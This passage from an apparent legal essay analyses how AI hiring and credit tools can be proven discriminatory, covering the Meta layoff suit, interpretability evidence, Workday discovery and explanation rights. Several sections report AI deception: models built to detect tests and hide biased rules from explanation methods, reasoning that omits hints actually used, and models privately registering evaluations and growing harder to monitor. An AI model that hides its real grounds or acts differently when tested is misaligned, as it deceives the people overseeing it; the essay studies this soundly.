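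People chose candidates of each race at equal rates when they had no AI advice or when the advice favoured no group. When the advice favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Some participants followed the advice even though they thought it was poor or unimportant. A recruiter who testifies that she gave the score little weight may therefore be sincere but wrong.

The participants were not recruiters filling real vacancies, and they had little to lose from a bad choice. Managers with more at stake do sometimes reject recommendations. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 companies that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test graded applicants, but managers could overrule it. The more often managers did so, the sooner their hires tended to leave. This finding may lead an employer to restrict overrides, which would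 shift the test's role from giving advice towards making decisions automatically.

People may also follow the same advice more readily for one group than for another. Green and Chen found this in *Disparate Interactions* (2019), where more than 500 online participants predicted whether criminal defendants would offend again or miss court. Seeing a computer's risk score led participants to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white defendants. In hiring, a recruiter might overrule the model for the man who spent a year travelling but not for Ana, though both have a 4. Whether or not the model was fair, Ana would then have a conventional claim of disparate treatment, with a human decision-maker and a man to compare herself with.

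These experiments measure average effects. Nobody sees the same person decide on the same applicant at the same moment both with and without the advice. Suppose that recruiters reject 50 out of 100 applicants like Ana without advice, and 90 out of 100 when a model advises against them. As with the model that answers partly at random, these figures only set limits on how many rejections the advice caused. It caused 40 of the 90 if it never helps an applicant, and up to 50 if some recruiters react against it and invite people they would otherwise have rejected.

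The chance that the advice made the difference in any one of these rejections is therefore between 44% and 56%, so even with this very large effect, we cannot tell whether the advice more likely than not made the difference.

An employer could produce better evidence by having recruiters record a provisional decision before they see the score. If the recruiter had entered "invite" for Ana and changed it to "reject" a minute after seeing the 4, the score would very probably have been the cause. But recruiters who know a score is coming may not put much thought into the provisional decision.

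### The Meta layoffs

A lawsuit against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, depends on whether people or programs decided whom to lay off. In April 2026 the company announced that it would lay off about 8,000 employees, roughly a tenth of its workforce. Of those selected, 26 sued anonymously in a federal court in California on 13 July. All had taken protected leave or sought accommodation for a disability, according to Ortutay and Olson (2026), in *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI*. Eight women had taken pregnancy or maternity leave, and four men had taken parental leave.

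The plaintiffs allege that Meta scored and ranked staff with a "constellation" of internal AI systems. Sellers (2026), in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*, lists a language-model assistant called Metamate, "second brain" agents trained on employees' messages and documents, productivity scores drawn from keystrokes and browser history, dashboards of how much each person used AI, and AI-assisted performance reviews. The complaint says that Meta did not pause these systems for employees on leave, so those employees' scores fell. Holland & Hart's *When 'Neutral' AI Metrics Aren't* reports that one plaintiff alleges her score for adopting AI dropped because the system treated her leave as a gap.

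The alleged mechanism is that taking leave lowers a worker's total output. Someone who completes ten tasks a week for 26 weeks has a total of 260. A colleague who works at the same pace but takes twelve weeks of leave has 140, or 54% as many. Dividing each total by weeks worked gives ten for both. If Meta used totals, it penalised leave, whether or not any program had a record of who was on leave.

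Meta denies this, saying that such decisions "were and are made by people, not AI". Linh Doan, a human resources director, declared that business leaders had selected people by documented, neutral criteria: job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location, job function, specialised skills and the efficiency of reporting lines. Wiessner reports in *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you* that the company also denied considering employees' use of AI when choosing whom to dismiss or conducting performance reviews.

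Even if people made every selection, as Doan says, that would not by itself answer the complaint, since Buck also made her own decision about Staub. One of Doan's criteria is past performance ratings. If a rating fell because somebody was on leave for twelve weeks, a leader who relied on it in good faith still passed on the effect of that leave. Much therefore depends on how Meta produced its ratings, which cannot be determined from the declaration's list of criteria.

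The plaintiffs also have claims that do not require a biased program or leader. Carlton Fields' *Lawsuit Challenges Meta's Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions* explains that the Family and Medical Leave Act bars employers from using protected leave as a "negative factor" in employment decisions. A score that falls during leave fits "negative factor" much better than "motivating factor". The rule protects the mothers and also the four fathers, who would struggle to claim that the same score disadvantaged them because of their sex. The plaintiffs also allege disparate impact, because more women than men take leave for pregnancy and caregiving.

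The rule against negative factors also covers hiring, but it would not necessarily get Ana an interview. The statute gives eligible employees up to twelve weeks of leave a year in most cases. If twelve weeks of her twelve-month gap were protected, removing them would raise her score from 4 to about 4.7, which still fails. Her protected leave would have been a negative factor but not a but-for cause. Courts disagree about whether a negative factor is enough, partly because the phrase "negative factor" comes from a Labor Department regulation and not from the statute.

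One allegation against Meta fits *Staub* more closely. An employee with a serious health condition says a manager warned him that taking medical leave would lead to his selection for the layoffs. If that manager had then lowered his rating to get him dismissed, and a senior leader had relied on that rating, the employee would have a cat's paw case regardless of what the software did.

The employees had signed agreements to take such disputes to private arbitration, so they asked the court only to keep them in their jobs in the meantime. On 17 July, Judge William Orrick refused a temporary restraining order. He found that the employees had raised "serious questions going to the merits" but had not shown that they were likely to win. He wrote that they could not contradict Meta's account of how it chose people because "they were not in the rooms where it happened". *Wave of the Future* (Black,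 2026) reports that he added that the arbitration would have to test the credibility of Meta's witnesses.

Emergency orders also require harm that money cannot repair. Orrick thought damages or back pay could make up for lost wages, health insurance, leave and shares. He was less sure about four employees whose visas depended on Meta and who would have up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change their status or leave the country. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* quotes him as saying that this was "likely" irreparable harm. He ordered Meta to explain how and why it had selected those four.

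At a hearing on 24 August, Orrick said the employees were unlikely to get a longer-lasting injunction either. The evidence so far had not persuaded him that they would probably succeed (Miller, 2026, *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*). He suggested that they use arbitration to ask for an independent audit of the layoffs.

Orrick's statements in July and August did not settle whether Meta's systems penalised leave. An auditor could test that by comparing employees' ratings before and after leave, then repeating the selection with output measured per week worked. Some names might stay on the list because leaders had cut a whole team or chosen those people for other reasons. For anyone whose name came off, the way Meta measured output would be a but-for cause of the dismissal, even if a person had approved every name. But arbitration is confidential,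 so other employees with the same kind of score might never see the result.

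## What tests of a model can show about why it decided

An engineer with enough access to a model can rerun it with one fact changed, or alter the numbers inside it partway through a calculation, whereas nobody can rerun the meetings where Meta's leaders say they chose whom to lay off. The tests on models produce several kinds of evidence, which help answer different legal questions.

| Evidence | What the tester does | Legal question it can help answer | What it cannot show by itself |
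| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input changes | Changes a fact in the file and reruns the model | Was that fact a but-for cause of the result? | Why the model responds to that fact |
| Feature attribution | Divides the score among the features | Which features counted against the applicant? | Whether the result would have been different without them |
| Probes | Tries to predict a trait, such as sex, from the model's internal numbers | Could the model have picked up the trait? | That the trait affected the decision |
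| Interventions | Changes the internal numbers linked to a trait and reruns the model | Did the model use the trait? | That anyone wanted it to |
| Chain of thought | Reads what a language model writes before its answer | Is there a stated ground for the decision? | That nothing else affected the answer |
| Translation into text | Uses another model to describe the internal numbers in English | What unstated information might have mattered? | That the description is true |

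Changing an input is the simplest of these tests, and name-swap audits rely on it. Removing the gap from Ana's file shows that the gap was a but-for cause of her rejection, but not why the penalty is 0.25.

A tester can also change only the facts she thinks of. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) presents a method that tests many concepts on applications for jobs, loans and university places, and reports those that significantly change a model's decisions without appearing in its written reasoning. The method requires stronger evidence as it tests more concepts, because a tester who checks 100 irrelevant concepts at the usual 5% significance level should expect about five false alarms.

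### Ana's gap and the choice of baseline

For a rule like Ana's, which adds up weighted features, feature attribution normally uses this formula:

contribution = weight × (her value − baseline value).

The baseline is the applicant with whom the method compares Ana. If that applicant has no gap, Ana's 12-month gap contributes −0.25 × (12 − 0) = −3 points. If the expert instead uses an average applicant with a four-month gap, Ana's gap contributes −0.25 × (12 − 4) = −2 points. Both figures are correct, and the model doesn't determine which one a court should use.

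An expert could choose a baseline that suits the client. The employer's expert might compare Ana with an ideal applicant who has a skill rating of 10 and no gap. Her skill rating and her gap would then contribute −3 points each and look equally important. If the baseline were other mothers who took twelve months off, her gap would contribute nothing. Discrimination lawyers already argue about whom to compare a claimant with, and choosing a baseline raises the same question.

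A factor's contribution to the score also does not establish that it was a but-for cause of the decision. With an average gap of four months, Ana would have scored 6 and got an interview. If the average were ten months, her gap would still contribute −0.5, but an average gap would have given her only 4.5, too low for an interview.

For more complicated models, a popular method called SHAP adds the applicant's features to the baseline one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each feature makes. In the version of Ana's case where she also lacks a required certificate, the baseline is someone who has the certificate and no gap. Whichever of the gap and the missing certificate is added first turns an invitation into a rejection, and the other then changes nothing. SHAP therefore assigns half of the rejection to each, although neither is a but-for cause. This might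 help her under the motivating-factor standard, but an expert who told a court that the gap "caused 50% of the rejection" would be misleading it.

### Fooling the explanations

SHAP and a related method called LIME test a model on artificial variations of a real file. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes programs built to exploit this. They judged real people by race or another sensitive trait, but switched to a rule based on a harmless feature when a file looked artificial. The explanations then often ranked the harmless feature as most important. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly detected emissions tests and changed how they ran during them.

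Later work, including *SHLIME* (2025), has looked for ways to defeat this attack. A court can reduce the risk more simply by asking for records of the model's decisions on real applicants, because a program that hides its rule only during tests still uses that rule on real applicants.

An explanation can be misleading without deception. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found activity in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict emotional situations, because the researchers had made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on AI has the same problem. Feature attribution, probes and even some causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of neural networks that have random weights and so have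 learned nothing.

A lawyer could usefully ask on cross-examination whether the expert ran the same method on an untrained copy of the network. If the method produces an equally convincing explanation about career gaps for the untrained copy, the explanation is little evidence of what the trained model learned.

### Information present and information used

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces an output. To build a probe for sex, a researcher collects a model's activations as it processes many CVs, labels each CV by the applicant's sex, and trains a small program, the probe, to predict the label from the activations. She then tests the probe on CVs that were not used to train it.

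A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about sex. This is unsurprising if the CVs include names. If the CVs are anonymised, it shows that the remaining facts still reveal sex, though a powerful probe might combine them in a way that the model never does. Neither result shows that the model used the information.

Suppose two models each calculate two internal numbers from Ana's CV. The first is 4, her score under the original rule. The second is 1 for a woman's name and 0 for a man's. Model A outputs the first number and doesn't use the second. Model B outputs the first number minus half the second, so Ana scores 3.5.

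A probe can read sex perfectly from either model. To find out whether the models use that information, a tester sets the second number to 0 and lets the calculation continue. Ana's score stays at 4 in Model A but rises from 3.5 to 4 in Model B. Model B therefore lowered her score because of her name, but the name was not a but-for cause of her rejection, because she needed 5.

This is close to what Weerts and colleagues would require for a proxy under UK and EU law, which is proof of both capacity and use. A probe is evidence of capacity, and an intervention is evidence of use.

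Interventions on real networks are harder to interpret. A network may store the same information about sex in several places, so a tester who removes one copy and sees no change cannot conclude that the model ignores sex. A crude edit can also damage the model so badly that its decisions change for unrelated reasons. One good way to check for this is to make an equally large edit unrelated to sex and see whether the decisions change as much.

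### Karvonen and Marks on hiring

Karvonen and Marks (2025) used input changes, written reasoning and interventions in one study of hiring, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They took 111 real CVs from information technology and varied the names to suggest a Black or white candidate, and a man or a woman. They then asked language models to decide whether to interview each candidate. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four Gemma and Mistral models with public weights. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

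With short, simple prompts, the instructions worked and the differences between groups were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Some prompts also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these changes, interview rates differed by up to 12%. For Mistral Small 24B, the difference rose from 2% to 11%. Wherever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. It persisted after Karvonen and Marks removed the language about diversity from Meta's description.

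A white or male applicant could therefore have a claim. As in other audits, the result depended on the prompt. With Meta's description, the three commercial models had a racial bias of 6–9% when they answered only yes or no. It disappeared when they had to write out their reasoning first, and came back with the instruction to accept only the top 10%. (These models are now old. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant differences in newer ones, though they used different prompts.)

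Karvonen and Marks next looked for the bias in the models' written reasoning. Using keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o, they found no case where a model mentioned race or gender as part of its justification. They also examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason at length before answering, reversed its decision when the name or other demographic signal changed. Its reasoning didn't acknowledge race or gender in any of these cases. Someone who read only the reasoning would have missed the discrimination that changing the inputs had exposed.

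The final part of the study was an intervention on the models with public weights. For race, the researchers used a separate set of invented scenarios to find the average activations for white and for Black people. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction, which one can think of as a line with white names towards one end and Black names towards the other. They then moved every candidate's activations to the midpoint of that line:

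v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

Here v is the original list of activations, u is the direction, v·u is the candidate's position along it, and b is the midpoint. The edit changes the activations only along u. They made the same edit for gender and applied both at every word and every layer.

The remaining bias was typically under 1% and always below 2.5%. This is good evidence that the models had used whatever the edit removed. It is harder to show that the edit removed only race, because a direction based on white and Black people may also capture other things the training text associates with them.

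A further experiment partly answers that concern. Karvonen and Marks took the names off the CVs and added membership of an alumni group from either a historically Black college, such as Howard or Morehouse, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown or Emory. Several models favoured the candidates from the Black colleges. The same edit, built without any data on colleges, greatly reduced this bias too. Colleges differ in prestige and much else, as they acknowledge. But an edit built from race labels should not have worked so well if prestige had been the whole explanation.

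### Whether the stated reasoning mentions what mattered

Written reasoning may be an unusually poor guide to why a model made a hiring decision, because there is nearly always a respectable reason to accept or reject a CV. Researchers have therefore also studied questions with right answers. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning gives the hint as a reason.

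*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When they trained models in a setting that rewarded using the hints, the models relied on hints more but mentioned this in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed an answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it was not consistently higher for bigger models.

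How often the reasoning acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. The rate was 79.4% when the prompt gave an answer supposedly obtained by breaking into the answer key, but 35.5% when the prompt claimed that the model had chosen a particular answer in an earlier conversation. A lawyer therefore can't assume that a model's rate for one kind of influence applies to race or sex.

These rates also depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. One of Young's hints was that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. The acknowledgement rate was 97.3% under a method that began by searching for phrases such as "professor said", but 53.9% when a language model judged whether the reasoning relied on the professor. The same problem would arise with Ana's CV. A model may write "Ana has seven years' experience" without giving any sign that her name affected its answer, so finding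 her name in the reasoning would not show that the model had acknowledged its effect.

DeepSeek-R1 had a "faithfulness rate" of 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that the rate was higher because his hints were more explicit, he used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the company may have updated the model. An expert who gives a court a single faithfulness rate should have to explain all three factors.

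Employers may not see the full reasoning. Young used a rough keyword search to compare the reasoning text with the final answer that a user normally reads, and found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway, so Young goes too far in calling this systematic suppression. But an employer that keeps only the final answer may be discarding the best evidence of what influenced the decision.

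A model's stated reasoning can also be unreliable when no hint has been planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to two contradictory questions and justify it differently each time. A tester could ask a hiring model whether Ana is better than Adam, then whether Adam is better than Ana. If it answers yes to both and finds new merits in whoever is named first, it is fitting its reasons to its answers. Models that write long reasoning before answering do this less often, but they still do it sometimes.

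When a model states a damaging reason, a tester can check whether the answer depends on it. Suppose the reasoning says a year's absence suggests a lack of commitment, and the model then rejects Ana. The tester can delete that sentence and have the model continue from that point many times. If the model now usually invites her, the sentence mattered. If it still rejects her, the absence may have played no part in the decision, or it may have counted against her even without being written down. Removing the gap from the CV would help to show which explanation is right.

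### Pretext and confabulation

People also give reasons that did not affect their decisions. In a 1977 study, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but nobody mentioned its position when asked why they chose it. Psychologists call it confabulation when someone sincerely gives a false explanation. The participants who followed a biased AI's hiring advice while thinking the advice unimportant may have made a similar mistake.

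A jury may infer discrimination from an employer's false reason because people who have an innocent reason seldom need to invent another. This inference is weak for a language model, which may give a false reason merely because rejections normally include a justification. Karvonen and Marks describe the reasoning in their study as a plausible rationalisation after the fact.

A model's false reason can be useful to a claimant. Suppose a model rejects Ana and cites a lack of leadership experience. A tester adds that experience to her CV, and the model still rejects her. The tester then restores the original CV and changes only the name, and the model invites her to an interview. If these results hold over many runs, the name affected the decision and the stated reason did not. The claimant can test for the real cause this way without accusing anyone of lying, whereas a jury in a case against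 a human recruiter has to infer the real reason from the lie.

An employer that passes on the model's explanation without checking it may also have given the court a false reason, but in good faith. A jury could conclude that the employer didn't know why it rejected Ana. That would damage its defence, but it is not a finding that the employer wanted to exclude women.

### Translating activations into English

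A newer method tries to recover what a language model has not written down. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a list of activations and writes a description in English. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the original list. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt list is close to the original, so the description has to contain information about the activations.

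The descriptions became more informative during training. They can reveal user traits, such as gender, that the model could infer from context. When Anthropic used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes took a situation to be a test without writing that it did.

Suppose the method produces the phrase "a mother returning from leave" while a model reads Ana's CV. As a court exhibit, the phrase has two weaknesses. First, the training doesn't directly reward truth. If the description wrongly calls Ana a nurse, and the word "nurse" leads the reconstructor to the right numbers, the pair still gets its reward. Second, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, the developers start the training with Claude's summaries of the preceding text, so a description of Ana as a mother might partly be a summary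 of her CV.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trace the false claims in these descriptions partly to the reward, which depends on a single best guess at the activations. Two descriptions can lead to equally good guesses while fitting quite different sets of possible activations. Their alternative rewards a description for narrowing down the whole set, and it limits the growth in false claims during training without making the descriptions less useful. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) also starts from the premise that current descriptions can be incomplete or wrong, and offers another training method.

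The other weakness, which probes share, is that even an accurate description of Ana as a mother shows only that the information was there. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did more to check the finding about tests. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* reports that they compared test transcripts with ordinary ones, made the prompts more realistic, and pushed the activations towards or away from awareness of being tested. The descriptions changed as expected each time. This shows that something inside the model tracks the difference between tests and real use, but not that every word of a description is right.

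### Interpretability in December 2026

A complete account of how a model reached a decision would make many of these shortcuts unnecessary, but the largest laboratories have become less confident of getting one soon. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks, which has proved difficult. The team now focuses on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Translation into text is one of the more successful approaches, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on it, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main defence.

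Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Not everyone has given up on the larger goal. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the evidence that networks jumble unrelated concepts together, and that most neurons are understandable even in very large models. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, experts may eventually trace a rejection neuron by neuron, but knowing what each neuron responds to is only the start of such an account.

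A model's written reasoning may be becoming less useful as evidence of why it decided. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model can take an applicant's sex into account without writing about it, then reasoning that doesn't mention sex is weaker evidence that sex played no part in the decision. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood.

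### Legal elements the evidence could support

This evidence could be most useful to courts on questions of cause. Input changes, repeated often enough to rule out chance, can show that a name or a career gap changed a model's output. Interventions can also show that the model used information about sex even when the CV only implied it. A claimant with both kinds of evidence would have a strong case that sex counted against her if the court accepts a causal reading of "motivating factor", but neither test would establish a motive in the ordinary sense if the court requires one.

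The intervention in Karvonen and Marks's study might also be a less discriminatory alternative. It lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points, and changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8% in settings without bias. A claimant could argue that an employer using one of these models had no good reason to refuse an edit with such small side effects. The edit also moves every applicant to the same midpoint, so it is easier to defend than a separate threshold for each race. An employer that rents a commercial model usually can't make this edit itself, though it could ask the vendor.

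Intent is much harder to prove. *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (2019) holds that intent is inherently human and that an algorithm cannot have it by itself. On that view, no probe or translation could show discriminatory intent in a model. The results could still show what people at the company knew when they kept using the model, but under *Feeney*, knowledge of the effect is not enough to prove purpose.

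For crimes that require knowledge, a prosecutor might want to show that an AI agent, such as one in the UK institute's cybersecurity tests, registered the harm while it was acting. Suppose a translation of its activations during an attack reads "the target is a real developer". This evidence would come from the attack itself, unlike an answer the model gave in a separate conversation. An investigator could then alter the activations so that the model treats the target as fictional, and rerun the scenario. If the model attacked more often after the edit, the information had made it somewhat less likely to attack. If nothing changed, the model may have registered that the developer was real and attacked regardless, or the translation may have been wrong.

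## Getting the evidence and the duty to give reasons

Ana has only a rejection email. To delete her gap and rerun the model, an expert needs the version of the model that scored her and the threshold the employer had set at the time. If Ana claims disparate impact, the expert also needs the other applicants' files, their results and their sex.

| What the expert needs | Who usually has it | What can go wrong |
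| --- | --- | --- |
| The model that scored Ana | The vendor | The vendor may have replaced it, or may call it a trade secret |
| The threshold and other settings | The employer | The employer may have changed them without keeping a record |
| Other applicants' files and results | The employer, often on the vendor's servers | Each company may tell her to ask the other |
| Applicants' sex, race or age | Often nobody | The expert has to estimate them or survey applicants |
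| Earlier bias tests | The vendor, the employer or their lawyers | They may be legally privileged |

Interventions on a model's activations are even harder to arrange, because they require the model's weights. If the employer rents a commercial language model, Ana would have to get the weights from the developer, which may have retired the model by then. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, notes that companies may also resist disclosing training data on the grounds that it is close to a trade secret. US judges can often address this concern by letting only the lawyers and experts see the material, but a claimant must first persuade a judge that her side should have it.

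### The *Mobley* discovery order

The Workday case has produced the most detailed ruling so far on access to this kind of evidence. On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler decided three disputes about what Workday had to hand over before trial.

The applicants wanted the data, code and results from Workday's own bias tests. Workday claimed attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. In *Upjohn* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the privilege covers communications but not the underlying facts, so a company can't hide a fact by telling its lawyer about it. The applicants argued that test data and code are technical materials, no matter who supervises the engineers.

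Beeler ruled for Workday. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* explains that she relied on a 2004 decision from Georgia, which distinguished raw data from a lawyer's choices about which data to compile and how to analyse them. Those choices can reveal the lawyer's thinking. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, it also mattered that the tests were meant for legal advice rather than business, and that Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator. Favro reports in *AI Governance* that Beeler nonetheless found the tests had "probative value", though they were not the best evidence of disparate impact.

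The applicants also lost their request for the records of people who had applied to Workday's customers. A US court can order a party to produce only what it possesses or controls, and Beeler held that Workday had no legal right to demand these records from its customers. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) quotes the contract, under which the customer owns "all right, title and interest" in its content. The applicants had already subpoenaed some customers, who told them to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged the parties to resolve this themselves.

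In November, Workday argued that for most of the people who had joined the age claim there was "no evidence" that its AI features had scored them, Bot Mutiny reports. That may be true, but applicants cannot know which features an employer switched on. Under an earlier compromise, described by HR Dive, Workday avoided disclosing its full customer list by giving an outside administrator only the names of employers that had enabled its AI features. The administrator would then check whether people were eligible to join. The fact that an employer had enabled the features does not show that they scored a particular applicant.

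Beeler did order Workday to produce its EEO-1 reports and its documents for the federal office that oversees government contractors, because Workday uses the same AI tools on its own applicants. Kim and Eisler explain that an EEO-1 report breaks down a company's workforce by job category, sex, and race or ethnicity. It leaves out age and does not count rejected applicants, so nobody can calculate a selection rate from it. The reports might still help show what Workday knew, for example if its own workforce changed after it started using the tools.

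### Testing through lawyers

Maatman and colleagues, who are lawyers for employers, advise companies to have counsel direct their bias tests. If a lawyer for Ana's employer had commissioned the consultant's January study of invitation rates, chosen the data and kept the results within a small group, Ana might never find out that the employer knew about the disparity when it rejected her in March.

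This has some merit, since a company that can test in private is more likely to test and may fix what it finds. But the *Mobley* order protects the tests whether or not the company fixes anything. US credit law has a better rule. It gives lenders a privilege for certain tests of their own compliance, such as sending in fictitious applicants, but only if they take appropriate corrective action when a test shows that they probably broke the law. The privilege does not cover statistical analysis of existing loan files, but Congress could write a broader version for employers.

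The order protects the lawyers' tests but not the model, so an expert who obtains the model can run the same comparison again. Workday had not argued in court that its tools were unbiased. The applicants said it had given up the privilege by mentioning bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet", but Beeler replied that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit was not enough. Houston Harbaugh warns that a company that defends itself with favourable test results would probably have to disclose the data behind them. District Judge Rita Lin upheld the order on 24 June, calling it "well-reasoned", but it does not bind other courts.

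Courts have also refused to protect AI material when lawyers had little to do with creating it. Favro contrasts *Mobley* with two cases in which claims of privilege failed. In one, a criminal defendant had generated 31 documents with Claude. In the other, a copyright case against OpenAI, a party tried to withhold a spreadsheet of prompts and outputs.

Routine compliance tests are harder to keep secret. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. The Harvard Law Review chapter surveyed 75 federal and state bills on AI discrimination and found that over 80% regulate a system's outputs, for instance by requiring tests, audits or reports. A company subject to such a law may have a basic audit for the public and a more thorough one for its lawyers. Keeping no records is also risky. CDF Labor Law points out that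 an agency or a claimant may be able to infer an adverse impact from the missing data.

### Ana's credit refusal

US federal law requires lenders, but generally not employers, to tell rejected applicants why they were rejected. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must notify an applicant of a refusal, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It must also give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score is not enough.

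The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in guidance issued in 2022 and 2023 that this duty applies even when a lender uses a complex algorithm, and that not understanding its own model is no excuse. The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so lenders and borrowers should be wary of relying on its circulars. The duty itself comes from the statute and the regulation, which remain in force and make no exception for complex models.

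Suppose a lender uses Ana's scoring rule but replaces the skill rating with a rating of her repayment record. She again has a rating of 7 and a 12-month employment gap, so she scores 4 when she needs 5. To find the principal reasons, the lender has to compare her with other applicants. The official interpretation of Regulation B suggests either those who only just passed or all applicants.

| | Points for repayment record | Points for employment gap |
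| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 7 | −3 |
| Average of those who just passed | 6 | −1 |
| Average of all applicants | 7.5 | −0.5 |

Compared with people who just passed, Ana did better on repayment and lost 2 more points for her gap, so the gap is the only reason. Compared with all applicants, she is half a point behind on repayment as well, and the lender could list both. This is the problem of choosing a baseline again, except that here the regulation allows either choice. If the lender chooses the first, its notice could read:

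> Dear Ana,
>
> We cannot approve your application for credit. The principal reason is an interruption in your employment.
>
> The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits creditors from discriminating against credit applicants on the basis of sex, among other characteristics.

(A real notice would list all the characteristics and name the agency that supervises the lender.)

The reason is true and quite useful, since Ana can check whether the lender has her employment dates right. But the lender does not have to tell her how many points she lost or why employment gaps count. Under the official interpretation, it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

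The notice also gives her no way to tell whether the gap is a proxy for sex or maternity leave. She would need to know who else had gaps, how they repaid their loans and how the lender treated them. For most consumer loans, the lender is not allowed to ask applicants their sex, so it might not be able to tell either.

A notice can be even less informative when a model combines features. If a lender used the Hill School model, a woman who left the school before 2000 might be given the reasons "school attended" and "year of leaving school". Both would be accurate, but neither would suggest that the model had singled out a group made up entirely of women. When a model uses many features, the notice also leaves out most of the decision. According to the official interpretation, more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. If a model takes 0.1 points off for each of 40 features, the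 four reasons on the notice account for 0.4 of the 4 points the applicant lost.

### The right to an explanation in the EU

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract. Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed CK's credit automatically and found it inadequate. CK asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result, relying on the GDPR's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions.

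In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that a company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

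By that standard, a lender could tell Ana that her gap took 3 points off her score, and that it would have accepted her with a gap of eight months or less. This is much better than the American notice because it gives her a but-for cause. But the right concerns her own data, so even with a perfect explanation she would not learn how the rule affects women as a group, and she might not know whether she has a claim for indirect discrimination.

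The Court also limited the trade secrecy defence that SCHUFA had relied on. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot simply exclude trade secrets from the right of access.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers high-risk systems, including most of those that select job applicants or assess people's credit. The decision must seriously affect the person, but it does not have to be fully automated, so an employer could not avoid the duty to explain by having a recruiter approve each score.

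It is less clear when this right begins. In July 2026, an amendment postponed the rules on high-risk systems in areas such as employment and credit to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so one could argue that it has applied since the original date, 2 August 2026. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them are among those postponed. Ana could safely rely on the right only from December 2027.

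### Making the defendant disprove the claim

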